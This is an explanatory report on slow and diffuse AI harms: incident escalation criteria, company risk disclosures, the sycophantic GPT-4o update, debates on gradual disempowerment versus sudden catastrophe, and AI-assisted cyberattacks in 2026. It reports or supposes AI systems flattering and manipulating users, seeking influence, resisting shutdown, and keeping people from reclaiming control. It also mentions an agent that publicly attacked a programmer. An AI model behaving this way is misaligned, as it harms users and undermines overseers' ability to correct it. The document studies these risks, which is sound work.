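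That estimate is probably much too high. It relies on failure rates from test conversations that OpenAI made difficult, and the company warns that these rates do not represent ordinary use. The two counts also measure different things, because most poor answers do not lead to an injury. But even if the estimate is 100 times too high, there were still tens of thousands of such conversations each year.

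### Ten incidents in an escalation test

Gomez and colleagues asked whether officials' criteria for escalating a recorded incident, meaning passing it up for an international response, would catch the cases that deserve one. They built a framework from AI laws and from rules in fields such as public health, finance and aviation, then applied it to ten incidents.

The framework has eight steps. Assessors first check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether an existing exemption, such as one for military use, excludes it. Some dangers, including AI help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model, then trigger escalation before anyone is hurt. Next, assessors group the incident with earlier ones that share a root cause, and rate the severity of the harm from 1 to 5. The last three steps cover spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

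| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hacking with AI, mass-produced sexual deepfakes, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian influence campaign, Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database of AI agents' login tokens, an AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role, military targeting with AI, a company's alleged failure to warn police about a violent user |

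The framework worked best for severe incidents with a clear start and an identifiable role for AI. It was harder to apply to the deepfakes and the psychological harm. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualized images an hour without the consent of the people shown. One image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, below the threshold of 4. Both cases qualified for escalation only because assessors could group many small harms.

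Even that result is uncertain, because Gomez and colleagues also reported that neither case reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical definitions, which don't cover distress or emotional dependence. Each case scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine these scores, so the decision to escalate must have depended partly on the assessors' judgment.

They identified four design patterns that lead authorities to miss incidents:

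- Most rules require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never find out what that person did next.
- Officials assess each incident alone. SB 53 has no provision for combining related incidents, whereas European financial firms must combine computer failures that share a root cause.
- Some legal thresholds are impractical. Under the EU AI Act, a developer would have to work out what a breach of each fundamental right looks like in its own data. SB 53's numbers are clear, but they exclude a data breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people.
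- Rules designed for discrete events don't suit standing conditions.

The first pattern mainly affects acute risks, the third affects acute and slow harms alike, and the fourth is the most serious for slow harms. Psychological harm from chatbots is always happening somewhere and always crosses borders, so an alarm would either sound constantly, and officials would learn to ignore it, or never sound at all. Gomez and colleagues suggested acting when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changes abnormally, which would require someone to set a tolerance.

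Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often real authorities would miss a slow harm. The researchers chose the cases themselves, and other assessors might have scored them differently. They tested their own framework rather than SB 53 or the European rules, and did not measure how many false alarms it would raise. Their criticism of the laws is based mainly on the wording, but SB 53's wording is clear enough to support it.

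### What companies tell investors

American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They don't have to mention a harm to other people unless it could also cost the company money.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested which AI harms meet that standard in practice. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used AI models to sort both into the MIT repository's 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had submitted filings both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company did not mention that type of risk in either set of filings.

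The difference between types was enormous. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of "social system harms". The latter group consists of disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and the concentration of power. Disclosure of other harms improved over time, while disclosure of these barely changed:

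| Kind of harm | Undisclosed, earlier period | Undisclosed, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

Companies disclosed 1% of social system harms in advance. If the gap arose simply because companies that cause these harms write less about AI, the figure would have been about 29%. That estimate comes from randomly reshuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents within the same year, 1,000 times.

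Allmendinger and colleagues think the explanation is whether the people harmed can penalize the company. Someone who suffers discrimination or a privacy violation can complain, sue or stop using the product. Disinformation harms the public, so usually no individual has a claim. Slowness alone can't explain why the devaluation of human effort, which government documents rarely cover, was among the types of harm that companies disclosed most often. One likely reason, consistent with the authors' explanation, is that artists and publishers can sue over copyright.

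The study probably overstates how much companies disclose, because it counted a general sentence about the right type of risk as a match. It also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Because it starts from incident databases, it counts a societal harm only if the harm produced an event that journalists could report, and it misses harms that build up without one. A gap in the filings does not mean that a company broke the law, since a harm to society may never become a material risk to the company's investors.

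### The GPT-4o update

Sometimes a company adds a slow harm to those it counts after a product is in use. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

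Several changes had been made, each of which looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably rewarded agreement. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, and for the most advanced models the company also checked for severe risks such as help with bioweapons. It had no release test for sycophancy. The automated results looked good, and the users in the trial liked the model. Some experts said it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it.

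The trial's basic weakness was that it measured whether people liked the answers, and sycophantic answers are easy to like. OpenAI's first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In it, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

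This was mainly a failure to choose the right harms to check for before a release. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, and the company's published principles for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of other people or obligations, but that research had not become part of the pre-release checks.

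OpenAI added emotional reliance to those checks six months later, after other events besides the April mistake had drawn attention to the problem. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. That month, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. Individual deaths and lawsuits may therefore have helped persuade the company to check for a diffuse harm.

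OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common certain signs of distress were. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so tiny percentages meant large numbers of people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
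| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't be added together. Gomez and colleagues cited about 500,000 users for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts combined, but the 0.07% covers only psychosis and mania.

These figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users would have been in distress without it, and some may have received useful help. OpenAI cautioned that its detection methods produce false positives, which can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. Suppose 0.05% of users show a sign, and the software finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.15% of users, two-thirds of them wrongly.

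OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. The first results suggest that the old tests had missed many failures. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 50% of the time, and the October version 97%. For other mental health conversations, the rate rose from 27% to 92%.

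The real improvement was probably smaller than these scores suggest. OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the conversations and used automated grading. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in hard conversations about emotional reliance, but they agreed with each other in only 71–77% of cases.

The new tests are a voluntary addition to OpenAI's ordinary safety checks, separate from its framework with thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. Most of them score individual responses, but reliance can develop over months. In *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI describes later work on risks that become clear only over time. That work so far covers self-harm and harm to other people, and the possible additions the company mentions are biology and cybersecurity.

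## Whether AI risk lists give sudden catastrophes too much weight

The laws and company frameworks that place duties on AI developers mostly concern sudden, severe events. Some researchers think this focus ignores a slower route to disaster, while others defend it because some disasters would be permanent. Much of the debate is about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

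### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasted two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, one abrupt event causes it. In the standard example, an extremely capable AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources and kills anyone who might switch it off. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken economies, governments and public trust over the years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

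Kasirzadeh illustrated the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it nearly impossible for people to agree on basic facts. Hackers get into homes through internet-connected fridges and mirrors, and use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier germs. Democracies have adopted mass surveillance, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

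Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, which leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust official announcements, which makes it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

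Most lists of sudden AI catastrophes would include the cyberattack that starts this collapse, but not the reasons the world couldn't recover from it. The scenario therefore gives a reason to add the condition of society to risk lists, but no reason to remove the cyberattack.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is only an illustration, and she gave no probabilities. She wrote that there was no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but that doesn't make the two equally likely. She considered the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replied that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic only partly supports her reply, because the same connections helped countries share research and vaccines, and most economies recovered.

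### How institutions could stop depending on people

In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a loss of control with a slow part and a fast part. In the slow part, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. It is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, for example, so the measurements gradually improve while the conditions they are supposed to track get worse. In the fast part, AI systems that happen to seek influence become widespread, and their behavior eventually causes a sudden breakdown.

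Christiano later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people might be unable to undo the change once they had handed most work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. A government that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and grant rights. If AI can do the same work, that reason weakens.

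| System | What it needs from people now | How AI could reduce that need |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labor, and spending that comes mostly from wages | Companies use AI workers, so people earn and spend a smaller share |
| Government | Taxes, officials, soldiers and police | Taxes come from AI profits, and automated forces do not refuse orders |
| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | AI creates and spreads ideas, including ones that harm people |

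The closest precedent is the rentier state, a country whose government relies on income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs less tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. But a government that needs less tax doesn't always become less responsive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward.

Kulveit and colleagues argued that one institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. If AI took most jobs, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state at the same time as it stopped depending on them. Companies made rich by AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

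They described a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but have little say, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The milder outcome would be hard to detect because economic growth and crime figures could look excellent throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) limits permanent disempowerment to cases where people have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way ever to regain it, so relying heavily on AI is not enough.

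### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objected that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, described feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that makes them better. People who lose their jobs or freedoms often organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so a worldwide slide in one direction seems unlikely.

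Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that a state with advanced AI could predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. But that applies only once a state has such a system, and people could resist much earlier. Resistance doesn't always succeed, though, and Jedlička acknowledged that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that people would keep control.

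Another objection is that people will still have political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes letting AI systems form a kind of corporation, argues that people could still vote, regulate AI and redistribute its wealth. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) replies that contracts and property rights protect people only while an AI gains more from continued trade than from breaking the agreement. It concedes that people would be safe if laws still bound AI after people had lost their leverage, and that an AI with limited goals might leave them enough to live on. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can make such laws or build such an AI.

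*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a rough guess that these outcomes are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want). It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* defended its argument in a discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. The researcher wrote that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. Countries in an arms race could all send brilliant AI diplomats and still not reach a deal, because each diplomat might also be better at making threats. The researcher was unsure, and said it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as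 everyone gets smarter together.

### The case for putting catastrophes first

People usually make technology safer by learning from failures, as they did after the Comet crashes. Nobody could do that after human extinction. Even a catastrophe that left survivors might destroy the institutions they would need to learn from it.

Slow harms usually leave more time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that society could deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas it might be too late once an AI takeover was visible. A short list is also easier to act on. A company can run thorough tests for three dangerous capabilities before every release, but it can't do the same for the 1,725 risks in MIT's repository.

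Developers may also be the wrong people to manage some slow harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control among its catastrophes. In its scenario, AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen after an AI model's release, through how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. This is a good reason for a company to leave mass unemployment off its release checklist, but it doesn't justify a government leaving it off its own list of risks.

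A simple calculation shows what the ranking depends on:

expected loss from a sudden catastrophe = *p* × (*D* + *r* × *V*)

expected loss from a slow harm = *h* × *T* + *q* × *V*

Here *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *D* is its immediate damage and *r* is the chance that society never recovers from it. The slow harm is certain to happen and does damage *h* each year until people correct it after *T* years, and *q* is the chance that it becomes permanent. *V* is the extra loss if either harm is permanent.

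Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and would kill 1 million people, with a 10% chance that society never recovers. Suppose a slow harm kills 5,000 people a year for ten years and then stops. Count a permanent loss as equal to another 100 million deaths. The expected loss from the catastrophe is then 1% × (1 million + 10% × 100 million), or 110,000 deaths. The slow harm causes 50,000. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the order:

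| Assumption | Sudden catastrophe | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 110,000 | 50,000 |
| Society always recovers from the catastrophe | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| People take 40 years to correct the slow harm | 110,000 | 200,000 |
| The slow harm has a 0.1% chance of becoming permanent | 110,000 | 150,000 |

With the other starting figures unchanged, the slow harm becomes larger than the sudden one if it lasts more than 22 years, or if its chance of becoming permanent exceeds about 1 in 1,700. Nobody can estimate the chance of permanent loss that precisely for either kind of harm.

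Many people who work on existential risk would choose a much higher value for *V*, because they count all the future generations who would never live. As *V* grows, the deaths along the way matter less, and the result depends mostly on how *p* × *r* compares with *q*. In the example, the catastrophe has a 1% × 10%, or 0.1%, chance of causing a permanent loss, so a slow harm with the same chance would be about equally important. Caring about the distant future is therefore a reason to put sudden events first only for people who also believe that sudden events are more likely to cause a permanent loss.

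Money isn't always best spent on the harm with the larger expected loss. Suppose a cheap national survey would help people correct the slow harm in 20 years instead of 40, saving 100,000 lives. The same money might barely change the chance of the catastrophe. A list can reasonably put catastrophes first even if it would be unreasonable to leave slow harms off.

### When slow harms limit the response

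The argument that slow harms leave time to respond depends on people using that time. In the calculation, the slow harm would be larger than the sudden one if people delayed acting for as long as they did with leaded petrol.

Some slow harms also become harder to correct the longer people wait. Both Christiano and Kulveit et al. described how each task that people hand to AI leaves them with less power to take it back. Less dramatic forms of lock-in are common. Jedlička noted that the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and that one of them became the standard largely because the Union won. Once everyone has built around a standard, replacing it is expensive, whether or not it was the best choice.

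A slow harm can also make a catastrophe worse, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Suppose society has a 10% chance of never recovering from the catastrophe, and ten years of declining trust raise that chance to 15%. The expected loss from the catastrophe then rises from 110,000 to 160,000 deaths. The slow harm accounts for those extra 50,000 deaths as well as the 50,000 it causes directly, so an assessor who scored the two risks separately would miss half of its effect.

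But smaller harms can also prepare people for larger ones. A company that loses customers' data may then fix weaknesses that hackers could have used in a much more damaging attack. A series of small shocks can weaken or strengthen a society, depending on whether people repair the damage and fix its causes before the next one.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Nearly every list of AI dangers included cyberattacks, usually as a disaster that a highly capable model could cause. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software companies were soon fixing flaws at record rates. But in late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

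Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined software made for testing an organization's defenses with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

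The rise seems to have taken time to become clear. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November officials still had not seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws companies were finding. The agency later dated the rise to September. Each attack looked much like those organizations had dealt with for years, so the main change was in their number.

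The change was easier to see in Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the earlier rate. Leaks over about half a year exposed some 260 million personal records, more than twice Japan's population, so many people must have had their data exposed more than once. *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the ruling party called the situation "a state of emergency in cyber space". *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) described a similar wave in South Korea.

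The Japanese figures may exaggerate the increase in attacks. News of other breaches can prompt companies to check their own systems, and an attack on one supplier can lead several customers to file reports. Investigators suspect AI in many cases but have not confirmed it in all of them. But these problems alone seem unlikely to explain an eightfold rise.

A list of single events would have included the right danger but probably missed that it would come as many smaller incidents. If each of the 830 breaches had cost $2 million, the total would have been $1.66 billion. That is well above the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the definition counts only damage from a single incident, so no breach would have come close to meeting it. Company thresholds might not have helped either, because they apply to what a company's own newest models can do, and many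 of these attackers used open models against old weaknesses.

Japan's regulator could detect the rise because companies already had to report breaches, which gave it a background rate. It didn't need to know in advance which attack would be important. Politicians also responded quickly, without waiting for an attack to cause a blackout or kill anyone.

These attacks are weaker evidence for the accumulative hypothesis because they increased within weeks, and each breach was a sudden event with an identifiable victim. They show that many ordinary events can add up to serious harm, but not that such harms will weaken a society until it collapses.

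They also don't show that the fear of one enormous attack was mistaken. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In December the agency announced a "major step change" in AI's ability to attack computer systems, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Restrictions on the most capable models may also have prevented worse attacks, though nobody can count how many.

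### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of existential risk research often complain that it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

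Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Whichever headlines they saw, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites this result to support the broader claim that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too.

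The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people care less about other harms. They are weaker evidence about risk lists, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a small team can test for both. Legislators' time and newspapers' space are limited too. For example, coverage of opioids fell after COVID-19 arrived. Reading a few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of public debate. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

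If these participants are typical, the results make it less likely that legislators and companies came to emphasize catastrophes simply because the public feared extinction most. A better explanation is that slow harms are hard to measure and responsibility for them is hard to assign, both legally and in practice.

### What the history of other technologies can show about AI

People were slow to deal with gradual harms from past technologies, which is good reason to doubt that they will deal with such harms from AI just because they have time. Nothing about AI removes the causes of those delays, such as a lack of baseline data and companies that profit from waiting.

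The same history partly supports putting catastrophes first. Governments eventually phased out leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons, and the North Sea herring recovered. The delays caused enormous harm, but they did not prevent people from acting later. Gradual disempowerment would be different because it would damage people's ability to act. Past technologies are weak evidence of how likely that is, because governments and companies still needed people to operate, and AI might change that.

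History is also a poor guide to the chance of extinction. Anyone looking back at past technologies belongs to a species that survived them, so the lack of a past human extinction is weak evidence that the risk was low. A history of neglected harms also does not prove that any particular fear about AI is correct, since people had similar fears about radio dramas.

AI has also spread much faster than leaded petrol did, which leaves less time to measure its harms. But software companies can change a product for all its users within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Lost skills and friendships take longer to restore, so some harms could last long after the software has changed.

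## Methods for finding and tracking diffuse harms

Some methods help people identify slow harms before a product's release, and others measure them afterward. Most come from fields such as environmental law, vaccine safety and banking, and few have a track record with AI.

### Supposing that the product succeeds

The easiest method is for a team to suppose that a product works and that everyone uses it, then ask what people would stop doing, rather than how the product could fail. The team can also ask who depends, as arXiv's moderators did, on the old way taking time or effort. The method requires a description of the product and people who know the activity it will change. It produces a list of ways harm could arise but doesn't estimate their size.

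The futures wheel, which the American futurist Jerome Glenn devised in 1971, extends this over time. Participants write a change in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in further rings. The UK Government recommends the wheel to organizations that want to explore chronic risks, with rings at 2 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 20 years. In the first ring, participants go through political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental effects, so that they don't consider only their own specialty. A wheel for the school tutor might include this chain:

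| Time | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Start | Nearly every pupil uses an AI tutor |
| 2 to 3 years | Pupils attempt fewer problems alone, and homework marks rise |
| 3 to 5 years | Teachers stop relying on homework, because marks no longer show what pupils know |
| 5 to 20 years | Employers set their own tests, and richer families pay for coaching in working without AI |

The British guidance recommends a mixed group of experts and an early stage in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable. It also says someone should ask about the upside if the discussion becomes too gloomy, or the downside if it becomes too cheerful. But it cites no evidence that the wheel finds more real harms than an ordinary discussion does.

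The outer rings are also very speculative, so the wheel is better for deciding what to measure than what to ban. If each consequence leads to five more, a wheel with three rings has 5 + 25 + 125, or 155, entries. If each link in a chain has a 50% chance of being right, an entry in the third ring has a 12.5% chance of being right. A vivid chain can seem more likely than that, as it did to the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman studied.

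### Adding up small effects in environmental law

American officials have tried for decades to assess small harms together. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, told agencies to consider each project's effects together with those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. In its regulations, the council warned of "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

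An assessor starts with something worth protecting, such as the salmon in a river, and lists everything that affects it. Suppose the salmon need water below 20°C, the river averages 18.5°C in August, and companies plan six projects that would each warm it by 0.3°C. Six separate assessments would find no problem, because any one project would leave the river at a safe 18.8°C, but all six together would bring it to 20.3°C.

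In practice, agencies often skipped this step. McCold and Holman (1995) read 89 of the shorter environmental assessments that federal agencies prepared in 1992 and found that only about two in five mentioned cumulative impacts. Two years later, Burris and Canter published a similar review, *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments*. These reviews are old, and they measured what the documents contained, not whether good assessments prevented damage. But the difficulty they point to persists, because an agency has to collect information about projects it doesn't control.

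The legal requirement has since weakened. The first Trump administration removed the definition of cumulative impacts in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2025 the council withdrew all its regulations under the act and left agencies to write their own procedures. That May the Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a new railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because those were separate projects. The act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects. Supporters of the changes argued that long reviews had delayed useful construction, which is a real drawback of asking assessors to consider everything.

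An equivalent assessment for AI would start with an outcome, such as pupils' ability to write, and estimate how AI tutors, essay generators and the chatbots on pupils' phones together affect it. No single company could do this, since none has its rivals' data.

### Europe's duty to look for systemic risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general legal duty to look for slow harms. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to users' mental and physical well-being. These risks can arise from a service's design and ordinary use, so assessors can identify them without an initiating event. Companies must also reduce the risks they find, submit to an independent audit and publish a report.

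Nineteen services published their first risk assessment reports under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2024. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that the services mostly blamed harm on what users posted and paid little attention to how their products worked. Snap, for instance, wrote seven pages on well-being but did not consider how its disappearing messages might encourage excessive use. The institute welcomed the openness but concluded that the reports added no new information about the risks or whether the companies' remedies worked.

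Some remedies did not match the risk. X acknowledged that heavy use of social media might increase depression, isolation and suicidal thoughts, then cited its ban on posts that encourage suicide or self-harm. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) pointed out that such a ban does little about heavy use. YouTube did better at naming the harm, considering whether its design could cause behavioral addiction in children. It listed break reminders among its remedies but gave no evidence that they worked.

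Later reports were only somewhat better. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) covers three rounds of reports from five platforms, many of them more than 100 pages long. It describes some progress, but also vague statements of risk and irrelevant or missing data. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change between the first two rounds in how platforms dealt with risks to public debate and elections. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the European board that summarizes these risks needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and draw on independent research.

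Several of these reviewers campaign for stronger regulation, and a company may have privately fixed a problem that its report describes only vaguely. But the reviewers agree that the public reports contain few figures, which anyone can check. A company required to assess slow harms can therefore publish a long report that contains no measurements of them.

The duty does give regulators something to enforce. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could harm its users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July, it made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram, which could lead to fines of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026).

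On November 6 the European Commission addressed a clear example of cumulative harm. The more a person watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes this as a "rabbit hole" that can damage mental health, even if each video might be harmless alone. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that the finding also has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. All these findings are preliminary, and the first came more than two years after TikTok's first assessment.

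The DSA's strictest duties now also apply to an AI chatbot. On August 31, 2026, the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision to settle many open questions. One is likely to be whether the risk assessment must cover people who regularly confide in the chatbot but never use it to search.

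### Pooling people's reports

Companies and regulators can also learn about harm from the people who experience it. Dai and colleagues developed a test of whether one group reports problems with a system unusually often. An administrator collects the reports and needs to know what share of all users belongs to each group. The test flags a group when there is strong evidence that

group's share of reports > β × group's share of users

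Suppose women under 30 make up 10% of an app's users. If the administrator sets β at 1.75, the test flags the group when it appears to account for more than 17.5% of reports.

Members of a group might simply complain more readily. If they file at most *b* times as many reports for the same amount of harm as the average user does, then

group's risk compared with the average ≥ β / *b*

Dai and colleagues used β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25 as an example, which allows for overreporting of at most 25%. A flagged group's true risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. But if the group overreported by 75%, the same calculation would give 1, and the flag would be no evidence of extra harm. The administrator can't work out *b* from the reports alone, and has to guess it or estimate it from other information.

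The test runs again after every report, so it can raise an alarm early. Checking this often would normally produce many false alarms, so Dai and colleagues used stricter thresholds that limited the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group to about 10%.

The researchers first tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the value of β. Had the tests been running in 2021, they would have flagged this group between February 22 and April 20. They would have flagged boys aged 12 to 17 between May 8 and June 6, around the time regulators authorized a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds. That is fast, but the researchers already knew which illness to look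 for, and people readily report a heart problem that follows an injection.

Mortgages were a harder case. Using 2019 data from three large American lenders, the researchers looked for groups that were often denied loans despite having healthy levels of debt. They had no complaint database, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. With β at 1.2, the version they recommended needed about 400 to 640 reports on average to flag a group, and the groups it flagged had a true risk 65–70% above average. With β at 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports. A faster version was less reliable. In one simulation where people with the worst finances complained most, it flagged groups whose risk was only 5% above average.

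The test's main weakness for slow harms is that it detects only unequal harm. If an AI tutor harmed every group of pupils equally, each group would file its normal share of reports and the test would flag none of them. The test also depends on people noticing the harm.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, proposed a broader system in which people could report any problem with an AI product, and many similar reports would lead to action. They knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI, but pointed out that an informal version had worked for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, when users posted examples online and OpenAI noticed. However, the sycophancy affected people across many uses and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A subtler harm to a small group might never attract attention that way.

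### Searching usage logs
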